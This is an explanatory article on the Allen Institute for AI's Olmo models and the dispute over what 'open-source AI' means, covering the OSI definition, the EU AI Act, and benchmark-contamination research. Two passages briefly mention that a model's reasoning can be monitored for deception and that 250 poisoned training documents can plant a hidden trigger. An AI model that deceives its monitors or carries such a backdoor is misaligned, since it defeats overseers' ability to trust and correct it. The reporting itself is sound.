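# The Allen Institute for AI and the definition of open-source AI

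## Ai2, the parts of an AI model, and why the label matters

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that builds language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main family of models is called Olmo, short for "open language model" and written OLMo before version 3. Most companies that call their models open publish only the finished model. Ai2 also publishes the training text, the code and the intermediate versions, and it argues that a model without these is not open source. The term has had a settled definition in software since 1998, but its meaning in AI is still disputed and now affects what some developers must do by law.

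### The institute

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014, and the Fund for Science and Technology, an Allen entity, remains a major funder. About 200 people worked there in March 2026, when chief executive Ali Farhadi stepped down after two and a half years, according to the Seattle news site GeekWire. Peter Clark, a founding member, became interim chief executive. The change stemmed from the cost of working on the largest models. Farhadi wanted to do that work, but companies spend billions of dollars a year on the computing, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, questioned whether a nonprofit should spend its donors' money on matching them. He called the cost of open research at that scale "extraordinary". Microsoft then recruited Farhadi, the researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, and Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, GeekWire reported.

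Ai2 has continued to work on Olmo and has a five-year, $152 million programme to build open models for science, backed by the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia. In August 2026 it reported more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024. The figure appears in AI Engineer's directory entry *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, which still lists Clark as interim chief executive.

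Studying other people's models would be cheaper, but Ai2 trains its own because other developers usually withhold what researchers need to study theirs properly. Farhadi told the Associated Press in February 2025 that the closed nature of the practice was the biggest threat to AI innovation. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that outside researchers should be able to examine the evidence for a developer's claims about safety and reliability instead of having to trust the developer. It also argues that withholding research materials limits who can take part, since universities and small laboratories cannot afford to recreate them. Ai2 is an interested party, because it competes for grants and users on its openness, and a strict definition of "open source" would cover its own releases but exclude most of its rivals'.

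### What goes into a model

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce them, a developer first gathers text, mostly from the web, and runs programs that remove duplicates and junk. Training code then feeds the text to the model, which repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch, the code adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Training on trillions of word pieces produces a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. A later stage, post-training, teaches it to answer questions and carry out requests. Throughout, the developer saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) and runs standard tests (benchmarks) to measure the model's progress.

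A release can include any of these pieces, and each has its own use to an outsider.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings, and adapt it with further training (fine-tuning) |
| Training data | Look up what the model read, check whether test questions were in it, and relate the model's behaviour to particular documents |
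| Data-processing code | See what the developer filtered out, and build an altered version of the dataset |
| Training code | Repeat the training, or repeat it with one thing changed |
| Checkpoints | Follow how an ability develops, and restart from a midpoint with a different recipe |
| Evaluation code | Reproduce the developer's test scores, and score other models in the same way |
| Licence | Do any of the above lawfully, within whatever limits the terms set |

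A firm that wants to run a private chatbot on its own servers needs little more than a model's weights. Ai2 acknowledges that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give organisations more choice and make them less dependent on a single supplier. But weights are much less useful for finding out where a model's behaviour came from.

That question is hard to answer without the training data, as a project at Georgia Tech illustrates. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of writing support a model's social reasoning, meaning its grasp of people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document shaped the model's answer to a particular question. This technique makes sense only if the researchers know that the model trained on the document,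 so the team chose Olmo 3.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the procedure. Olmo 3's dataset, Dolma 3, holds about 1.26 billion documents in 576 categories. The team sampled 5.68 million of them, just under 0.5%, and added up the influence estimates by category for four benchmarks. Answers on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social understanding, drew unusually heavily on literature, customer-support exchanges and question-and-answer threads. Answers on the other three benchmarks, which covered science reasoning and factual knowledge, drew more on technical and expository prose. In the kinds of text they drew on, even answers about social science looked more like answers about physics than like those requiring social reasoning.

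Influence scores are estimates, so the team tested them by making the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This comparison makes the result much more persuasive than a correlation, although the test covered one category of text in one model.

Researchers can use checkpoints to study when a model learns particular skills. In a study that Ai2 described, researchers gave maths problems to successive Olmo checkpoints and found that the model tends to learn skills in roughly the order schools teach them, such as arithmetic before algebra, even though its training text is not arranged in that order. Another group, at Arb Research and several universities, used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.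 They could not have shown this from a finished model's scores alone, because those scores might themselves be inflated.

Ai2 has begun to build models solely for this sort of work. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that share one design and one training recipe. Researchers can compare sizes under matched conditions, or start from a checkpoint and try something else.

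### What "open source" meant for software

Whether a model needs all of this to be called open source depends on what the term was meant to do. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit, and a compiler translates it into machine code that a computer can run. Someone who has only the machine code can use the program but can hardly change it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that has maintained the Open Source Definition since 1998, therefore requires source code. The code must be in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program, which rules out deliberately scrambled code and partly translated output.

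Most of the rest of the definition concerns the licence. Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at Ai2, went through the definition's ten headings in March 2024 in *The koan of an open-source LLM*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. Some protect the right to redistribute the software and to make derived works. Two others forbid discrimination, one against persons or groups and the other against fields of endeavour. A licence that bars military use or use by very large companies, for example, fails the test however generous it is otherwise. Lambert considered the ban on such limits a core piece of the definition. He also suspected that people writing the definition today would have produced something very different, given how politically charged AI is.

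The definition's licence requirements apply to AI without much trouble, but its source-code requirement is harder to apply because no single part of a model serves the same purpose as source code does in a program.

Weights resemble machine code in that people cannot read them and an automatic process produces them. On that analogy, the source would be the training data together with the code, and Ai2 leans this way. When Ai2 launched Olmo 3 in November 2025, InfoQ (2025) quoted the institute's view that sharing only the final result "misses the crucial context needed for modifications and improvements".

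The analogy is weaker when we consider which form people prefer to modify. A programmer edits the source code and recompiles it, often in minutes and at almost no cost. People who want to change a large model rarely edit the data and retrain it, which can take weeks on very expensive hardware. Instead, they fine-tune the weights, which does not require the original data. Judged by common practice, the weights can reasonably be considered the source.

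But fine-tuning starts from what the model has already learned. A researcher who wants to know how the model would have turned out without certain text, or with a better filter, needs the training data. The preferred form for modifying a model therefore depends on the intended change, which a definition written for software didn't need to cover. Such a definition also didn't need to cover source material owned by other people, because programmers can usually license the code they wrote. A model's training text is largely other people's writing, which the developer may have no right to republish.

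The Open Source Initiative (OSI) holds in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that the traditional view of code and licences cannot guarantee the freedoms to use, study, share and modify an AI system. The definition, which dates from October 2024, requires a detailed description of the training data but does not always require the data itself. The OSI says it wrote the definition partly because governments had begun to regulate AI and policymakers needed a common understanding of the term "open-source AI".

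### What the label decides in law

A law can regulate AI models without using the open-source label. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month, would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than a set amount of computing. It had no exemption for open-source models. Developers of open models objected in particular to a duty to be able to shut a model down, because they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Legislators narrowed that duty to copies under the developer's control.

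The European Union's AI Act does use the label. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for which models those are: training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model can generate language, images or video. Such a provider must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give documentation to companies that build on the model,
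- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first three duties but not the last two. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Ai2's models fall between the two thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of word pieces in the training text. For the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and roughly six trillion word pieces, that is about 10²⁴ operations. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market, so Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle, can be a provider without selling anything in Europe. An exemption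 from appointing a representative there would therefore be useful to it.

Lambert credited the French company Mistral, which had become known for releasing weights, with pushing the law towards this carve-out. In early 2024 Mistral announced a $15 million investment from Microsoft and a new large model that it offered as a service. Lambert said this made some people in the EU feel betrayed.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines require that anyone be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, or requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. Meta put a clause of this last kind in the licence for its Llama models. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to keep the same terms when they pass the model on. It may also include proportionate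 safety restrictions on especially dangerous uses, whereas the 1998 definition does not allow any field of use to be excluded. A developer who charges businesses for the model loses the exemption, even if academics can use it free, and so does one who offers the model only on a website that carries paid advertising.

These guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer that wrongly calls its model open source and skips the documentation therefore risks a fine, although models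 that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, but need not publish the training data. The licence must also be free enough, so a laboratory that publishes all of its data and code but forbids commercial use does not qualify. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that an open-source release need not reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, and gives this as the reason why the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory for all providers.

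## Open-weight and fully open models

Anyone can download, run and adapt the trained weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, methods, checkpoints, evaluations and documentation, according to Ai2's July 2026 essay. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's launch announcement of November 2025, requires only public data, code and weights for fully open base models, and counts Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus among them. Neither list includes a licence, although Ai2 usually releases its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download.

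### From "truly open" to "fully open"

Ai2 launched OLMo in February 2024 as a "truly open-source, state-of-the-art large language model". The release contained the pretraining data, training code, weights, training logs, evaluation suite and more than 500 checkpoints per model. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the project, compared studying a model without its training data to studying the solar system without a telescope. VentureBeat reported that OLMo was the first truly open-source language model, then corrected the article because there had been earlier ones. Two of them were BLOOM, which a large research community trained in 2022, and Pythia, a 2023 suite from the research group EleutherAI.

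Ai2 switched to the term "fully open" with OLMo 2 in November 2024, a month after the OSI published its definition of open-source AI. "Fully open" was a term that Ai2 could define for itself. With Olmo 3, Ai2 introduced another term, "model flow", which it defines as every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create and modify a model. The reasoning is that someone who wants a model with deep knowledge of medicine, for example, may do better to add medical text midway through training than to fine-tune the finished model. To do that, they need a checkpoint from that point and the recipe for the rest of training.

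By July 2026 Ai2 was also making its case in terms of national policy, arguing that American researchers increasingly depend on capable open models from abroad and need domestic ones that they can inspect as well as run. Between 30 November and 3 December 2026, in what it called a week of fully open research, the institute released four projects: the small Olmicro models, the research agent DR Tulu 2, the MolmoWeb 2 family of web-browsing agents, and Molmo 3, which interprets images and video. The older phrase "truly open" is still in use. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* calls the agent both "truly open" and "fully open".

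### What open-weight developers hold back

OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. GeekWire reported that OpenAI described their architecture in some detail, including the number of layers and parameters, but said only that the training data focused on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a more recent open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classes Moonshot's Kimi models as open-weight and compares the licences.

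| | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Custom, with conditions for large businesses |
| Training data | Yes | No, only a brief description | No |
| Training code | Yes | No | No |
| Checkpoints from during training | Yes | No | No |

Olmo 3 and gpt-oss have the same licence, so they differ only in the other rows. Kimi K3 differs from gpt-oss mainly in its terms, which require companies that sell access to the model to get a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. A condition like this would probably disqualify Moonshot from the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, but the term "open-weight" applies equally to Kimi K3 and gpt-oss.

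Hajishirzi, then Ai2's senior director of AI, responded to gpt-oss for the institute. She said Ai2 was excited to see OpenAI join the effort, but added that the release "brings into focus the unresolved debate over what constitutes meaningful openness". In her view, meaningful progress also requires open data, transparent training methods, checkpoints from earlier in training, and shared evaluations. She called for the industry to agree on deeper standards of openness that outsiders could verify.

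OpenAI had offered another kind of transparency. It said it had avoided directly training the models' written reasoning so that researchers could monitor it for signs of misuse or deception, and it announced a $500,000 challenge to find new safety problems. Researchers can do that work with the weights alone, and they can learn something from it about how the model behaves, but very little about why.

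### The argument from scientific study

Ai2's case for releasing more than weights comes down to three steps:

1. To study a model scientifically is to trace its behaviour back to its training.
2. Nobody can do this with the weights alone.
3. Science therefore needs the data, code and checkpoints, and so does any trust that rests on independent checking.

This claim is too strong as a general account of research on models. Plenty of good work looks only at a model's behavior or internal workings. Lambert's lecture lists open-weight models that researchers have used, from Meta's OPT in 2022 to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in 2026. In places Ai2 makes the more defensible claim that closed systems leave some questions "difficult – or impossible – to investigate". For example, researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information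 it actually relies on. They could hardly have done this without knowing what was in its training data.

The work on paraphrased benchmark questions by Arb Research and its university partners is a useful test because only some of it required the training data. Developers usually keep test questions out of their training data by searching for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which such searches miss. These are training items that share little wording with a test question but pose the same task, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

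The team took a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data used to post-train its Instruct version. They used an embedding model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The conversion took two days on eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). For every question in two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems), the researchers retrieved the closest passages and used a language model to classify whether each was a duplicate. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the model missed a fair number of true duplicates but rarely flagged false ones, so the counts are probably too low.

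Ai2 had filtered the data for test questions, but every MBPP question still had at least one duplicate there, as did 76% of the CodeForces questions. The team reproduced Ai2's filters and found that the filters removed under 6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, used in the last stage of post-training, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported scores. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think it probably rose because the model had trained on the test puzzles. Ai2's staff had missed the copies despite having complete access, and Ai2 has since corrected the data. An outsider with only the weights might have suspected contamination after probing the model for memorised puzzles, but could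 not have counted the copies.

To find out how duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned models on them. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark that tests reasoning about long stories. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on passages that were only similar to the stories made little difference. Training on the rewritten mysteries did not raise Olmo 3's score on a related mystery benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the gains don't carry over, because the model does barely better than guessing on that benchmark.

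Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. Rewritten logic puzzles hardly helped, and one heavily altered set made the model worse. Rewritten MBPP solutions raised scores by 7 points on unseen MBPP questions and from 55% to 67% on a different programming benchmark, which looks more like real learning than inflated scores.

A further experiment tested a realistic level of contamination. From the MBPP search, the team estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question, and they mixed rewritten mysteries into ordinary post-training data at that rate. The contaminated copy of Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on unseen mysteries than a cleanly trained copy, partly because the clean copy had got worse. The gaps for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 were 9.9 and 11.4 points. Alibaba does not publish its training data, but this did not affect the comparison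 because the clean and contaminated copies started from the same weights.

Researchers can measure how duplicates would affect a model using only its weights, but they need the training data to find out whether it contains those duplicates. Ai2's summary of the study also credits intermediate checkpoints, but the paper relies on them much less, since the fine-tuning began from the ordinary base and Instruct models.

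It is still unclear how much of any published score comes from semantic duplicates. Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), compares training with and without contaminated data and finds that contamination inflates scores on some benchmarks and has no effect on others. An entire maths benchmark, GSM8K, had leaked into the data, but the model did better without it. The developers of another model, Marin, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked questions being formatted differently from the test.

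Developers can also miss contamination even when they watch their checkpoints closely. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes such a case in Soofi S, whose developers included paraphrased benchmark material in the training data and later found that it had contaminated the model's result on GPQA, a test of science questions. They had not noticed the problem in the checkpoint scores because slow inflation looks the same as progress. They now check each dataset against an approved list and screen the final mixture for overlap with their tests.

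Publishing everything can make a model look worse than closed models. Readers of the Arb Research paper could easily conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, when it is simply the model whose data outsiders could search. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a perverse incentive against transparency, and it will probably persist while most developers keep their data private. A developer could let a few chosen auditors search its data in confidence. That would show how contaminated one model is, but nobody else could repeat the work or build on it.

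Having the training data is also not enough to trace a model's behaviour to it. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds phrases in a model's answer that also occur in the training text. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tested it by asking for a short biography of himself. The answer wrongly described him as co-founding one AI company and working at another, and none of the documents OlmoTrace found were related to him. Matching phrases can reveal copying, but it gives little evidence of what caused an answer. The influence estimates in the Georgia Tech study come closer to showing this, but they required a research team and a lot of computing.

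### Whether most users need the rest

Most people who download a model run it or fine-tune it on their own documents, and never look at its training data. For them, gpt-oss is about as open as Olmo 3. Ai2 can accept this, since its argument is about what researchers need. It could add that ordinary users depend on other people to check the data. Willison cites an Anthropic finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model of any size, and notes that outsiders cannot audit the data behind most open-weight models. Publishing Olmo 3's data makes an audit possible, but the dataset has more than a billion documents, and finding 250 bad ones without knowing what they look like would be very difficult.

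Cost is a more serious objection. Few groups can repeat the training of a large model even if they have every file. For Olmo 3.1, an update in December 2025, Ai2 ran the reinforcement-learning stage of its largest model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Lambert helped build Olmo and has since become executive director of Trillium Labs. He told an audience at Cornell in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for lack of resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) considers the problem solvable, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

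However, much of the research that Ai2 cites avoids full retraining. The Arb Research team's embedding work took fewer than 400 GPU-hours, and each of its realistic-dose runs took between five and eight hours on a single GPU. Small models also reduce the computing power needed. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Some university laboratories could manage at least the smaller runs. A trend line through the four smaller models also predicted the largest model's benchmark average to within 0.3 points. Ai2's figures do not show whether lessons from a model of 2.7 billion parameters hold for one a hundred times larger.

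The remaining objection is that the weights already count as the source, since most people change a model by fine-tuning it. On that view, OpenAI has published gpt-oss in full. The Arb Research experiments lend this some support, because the team altered Qwen models, whose training data are secret, as readily as Olmo. Ai2 is right that some changes have to be made earlier in training, but it gives no figures on how often people want to make them. The popularity of fine-tuning suggests that most purposes don't require such changes.

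The objection, however, is about what "open source" means. Someone can believe that weights qualify as source and still agree that scientists need the data. That need gives developers a good reason to publish more, but to make the data part of the definition, Ai2 also has to maintain that the freedom to study a model includes studying how it was made.

### Whether two categories are enough

Lambert was already unhappy with a simple division into open and closed in March 2024, when he worked at Ai2. He proposed three groups in Interconnects:

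- **Openly trained** models, such as OLMo and Pythia, have their data, training code and weights available without restrictions on use.
- **Permissible usage** models come with base weights and the code to run them.
- **Closed** models include GPT-4, and also any fine-tuned weights that someone uploads without much information.

The scheme mixes what a developer publishes with what the licence allows. A model with public data but a ban on commercial use would not qualify as openly trained and would be grouped with models whose data are secret. Lambert asked whether a model would still count if people had to apply for access to its dataset. Following the example of Creative Commons licences, he suggested short codes for restrictions, such as "N.O." for a ban on training other models on the outputs. He also expected the big companies to resent any scheme that lowered their rank.

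In his October 2026 lecture, Lambert distinguishes open weights from open source, by which he means weights plus training data and code, and treats licences separately. He also calls openness a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example of something in between, because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data. Under Ai2's two labels, Nemotron is open-weight, the same as Kimi K3, but the difference between them is large for a researcher. With part of the training data, a researcher could use the Arb Research method to show that a test had leaked, but not rule out a leak.

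Ai2's latest releases also vary in how complete they are. Olmicro comes with the data, code, logs and 1,707 checkpoints of its base models. According to a summary on a Korean forum for users of the software library PyTorch, *Olmicro* (2026), the announcement also reports that post-training can greatly improve the models' maths, but the list of released items includes neither the post-trained models nor the code for making them. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026), Ai2's announcement of the model of that name, described it as having open weights, data and code. A day later, *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, noted that the training code had not yet been released. Whether a release is fully open can therefore depend on the day someone checks, and on whether the label covers only the models in the release or every result in the announcement.

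Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, would stop drawing a single line between open and closed AI. In 2024 it and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy specialists, and the effort led to a framework published in *Communications of the ACM*. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, which Mark Surman wrote in August 2026, explains that the framework describes how open each part of a system is, such as its data, code, weights and documentation. The framework deliberately names no correct level of openness. It also holds that a model's risk depends on the safeguards and moderation around it as well as on the model itself, so a list of released files cannot settle whether a release is safe.

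A gradient of openness would describe Nemotron, Kimi K3 and Olmicro more accurately than either of Ai2's terms, but it would be easier to exploit. A company that publishes one harmless component could truthfully claim a place on the gradient, and adding the components up into a score would encourage developers to chase points. Lambert complained about this in 2024, when CroissantLLM's developers advertised the French–English model's score on a Stanford transparency index. A gradient also does not help a regulator decide whether a developer gets an exemption, because that decision is yes or no.

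## The Open Source AI Definition and how Ai2's models fare under it

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which the OSI released as version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI system is open source. Ai2's Olmo models pass easily because Ai2 publishes its training data, while the definition requires only a detailed description of it. People who care about open source have argued since the release about whether a description is enough.

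### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms, which it takes from the older Free Software Definition. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To do this, people need the system in the "preferred form" for making modifications, which for machine learning means:

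- all the code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence,
- the parameters, such as the weights, under OSI-approved terms, and
- "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must fully describe all the training data, including its origin and characteristics and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any training data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The definition does not require the developer to release the data itself, although some press reports in 2024 said that it did. The same requirements apply to weights that are offered on their own as "open source weights".

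People often quote the skilled-person test in an older form. A draft from August 2024 required enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data", and Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, repeated those words in the launch announcement from the Open Source Initiative (2024). The final text omits them. It also requires a "complete" description of the data, which is slightly stricter than the "detailed" one required by the first release candidate, *The Open Source AI Definition – 1.0-RC1*. No version defines "equivalent". A rebuilt model might match the original's test scores and still answer many questions differently. The text also doesn't specify whether the skilled person has the original developer's computing budget.

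The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes and states a stricter requirement for one of them than the definition does.

| Class of data | What the definition's text requires | What the OSI's answers add |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | A complete description, and its location if it is public | The developer must share it |
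| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | A complete description and its location | The description also serves as a record if the data disappears |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | A complete description and where to get it | Nothing of substance |
| Unshareable: patient records, for example | A complete description | Enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure |

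This matters for a developer that could lawfully publish its dataset but would rather not, because a thorough description satisfies the definition's text but not the answers. In 2025 the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* again took the stricter position, asking for the complete data unless distribution "isn't possible". A year later the OSI again asked for either the data or a detailed account of it, without that condition. The OSI's board approved the text of the definition, so the looser reading is probably the one to rely on.

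Olmo satisfies both readings, apart from legal doubts about some of its data. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which the definition mentions only as something the parameters "might include".

### How the data requirement fell away

The OSI began this work in 2022 and at first planned to finish in 2025. The partners it consulted thought that was too slow because they feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning and that European regulators would write their own definition first. The OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024 and insisted that the definition come with examples of real systems that met it. The European Commission still wrote its own test in 2025, which requires less information about data than the OSAID does.

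In February 2024, about 30 volunteers split into four groups to study BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia and the computer-vision library OpenCV. They voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Training code and weights came out as "required" and data-preparation code as "likely required", but training datasets only as "maybe required". In its report on the process, the Open Source Initiative acknowledges that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, to see what would happen if it did not require the data.

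Volunteers then reviewed 13 systems whose developers called them open. The OSI wanted to know whether a definition without a data requirement would include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama, Grok and Microsoft's Phi. The definition did both, and Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the research group LLM360 passed. BLOOM and two others would have passed with different licences, and Llama 2 was among four that failed.

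Testing a rule on real cases is sensible, but this trial could not show that the OSI had chosen the right rule, because the OSI had decided beforehand which systems should pass. A requirement to publish the data would also have excluded Llama, but the OSI was concerned that it would exclude Pythia as well.

### Ai2's part in it

Two volunteers from Google, Amanda Casari and Abdoulaye Diack, reviewed OLMo. Their review was more independent than some others, since three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, which developed it, and LLM360 reviewed its own models. But the volunteers were working from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition, and most of the reviewing took place in May 2024, when only the first generation of OLMo existed. The OSI says the results "are not certifications of any kind", partly because most of the volunteers could not find the documents they needed to finish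 their reviews. The OSI approves licences and does not certify AI systems.

There is little record of Ai2's involvement in the process. The OSI's report lists no Ai2 staff among the workgroup members, the reviewers or the participants in a workshop on training data that the OSI held in Paris in October 2024. Ai2 also did not endorse the definition at its launch, although EleutherAI and LLM360, whose releases most resemble Ai2's, did.

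It is unclear whether Ai2 endorsed the definition later. *What's Open Source AI?*, an OSI page copied to an unrelated website in May 2025, lists Ai2 among the organisations from which the OSI was gathering endorsements. The OSI's *2024 end-of-year review* counts more than 20 endorsing organisations and names four, not including Ai2. The OSI's *Endorser organizations* page had well over a hundred signed entries in July 2026, none from anyone at Ai2. Ai2 may have endorsed the definition as an institution without any of its staff signing, or the OSI may have counted it too early. Without a statement from Ai2, it is safer not to call the institute an endorser.

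The best guide to thinking inside Ai2 at the time is *On the current definition of open-source AI*, a post Lambert wrote for Interconnects in August 2024, while he still worked at Ai2. He wrote it partly to check that his own views and Ai2's strategy were up to date with the draft definition, then at version 0.0.9. Some people, he wrote, want every detail documented so that others can reproduce a model, and others call a model open source if they can download it and use it easily. OLMo belonged with the first group and Llama with the second. The draft was a compromise between the two groups, and Lambert defended it.

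He mainly argued that a workable definition cannot require developers to do something that may be illegal, such as republishing other people's copyrighted text. If someone has their personal details removed from a published dataset under European privacy law, the dataset no longer matches the one the model trained on, and Lambert asked what then happens to the model's open-source status. Data also disappears when links break or hosts withdraw datasets, so a developer acting in good faith may be unable to keep its sources available.

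Lambert expected the definition to matter mainly to regulators, who could use it to decide which systems to exempt. He thought developers would go on using Llama whatever the OSI decided.

His position is interesting because Ai2 stood to gain from a requirement to publish training data. But he was writing in his own newsletter, and Ai2's own OLMo might have failed a stricter definition that required data everyone may lawfully reuse.

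### Dolma as the hard case

Lambert admitted in the same post that only some of Dolma, the dataset Ai2 built for OLMo, was totally clear of these legal questions. The first version contained about three trillion word pieces from web pages, scientific papers, computer code, Reddit posts, old books and Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reshare its articles. The web pages come mostly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, and their authors usually hold the copyright and never agreed to let anyone republish them. The books come from Project Gutenberg, which checks that they are out of copyright in the United States, but the OSI points out in its answers to critics that other countries define the public domain differently.

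Ai2 released the Dolma dataset in August 2023 under its own ImpACT licence, which barred certain uses and required people to report on what they built. Software under terms like these would not have met the 1998 definition. In April 2024 Ai2 moved Dolma to the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which allows any use as long as people give credit. The new licence covers only Ai2's rights in the collection. Ai2 does not own the web pages in it, so people who use Dolma still have to respect the terms of the original sources.

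Anyone can therefore download and search Dolma, which is all that a study such as Arb Research's needs. It is much less certain that anyone may lawfully copy, alter and republish all of it in every country. In the OSI's scheme, a large part of Dolma looks like public data rather than open data. OLMo can pass the OSAID even if this question is never resolved, because the definition requires open terms for the description of the data, not for the data itself.

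Publishing a dataset like this also exposes the developer to complaints. Lambert expected open developers to bear the consequences of the whole industry's careless data practices, because they would eventually be the only ones saying clearly what data they had used. He described legal action by the *New York Times* against Common Crawl as especially harmful to them. The companies that train the top closed models can build their own web crawlers, but researchers with less money depend on shared archives.

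### The case for requiring the data

Three days after the launch, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, published *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024). He argued that the public must be able to reproduce the scientific process of building a system, and that this requires stronger rules on disclosing and licensing the training set. He blamed the weaker rules on the OSI's view that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it, which he thought gave too much influence to companies that would profit from having their systems called open source. He also thought that the OSI had too few systems to generalise from in 2024, and that it should have involved the novelists, musicians and other artists whose work ends up in training sets.

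Kühn was more cautious about the remedy. He believed public, freely licensed training data was ideal but did not know whether it was the only acceptable arrangement, and he expected that question to take at least a decade to answer. In the meantime, he wanted the OSI to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations.

Security expert Bruce Schneier called the Open Source AI Definition terrible in November 2024, arguing that training data is a neural network's source code because it is how the network gets programmed. Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, saw no need for a new one. He would have applied the original to AI and treated the training data as source code.

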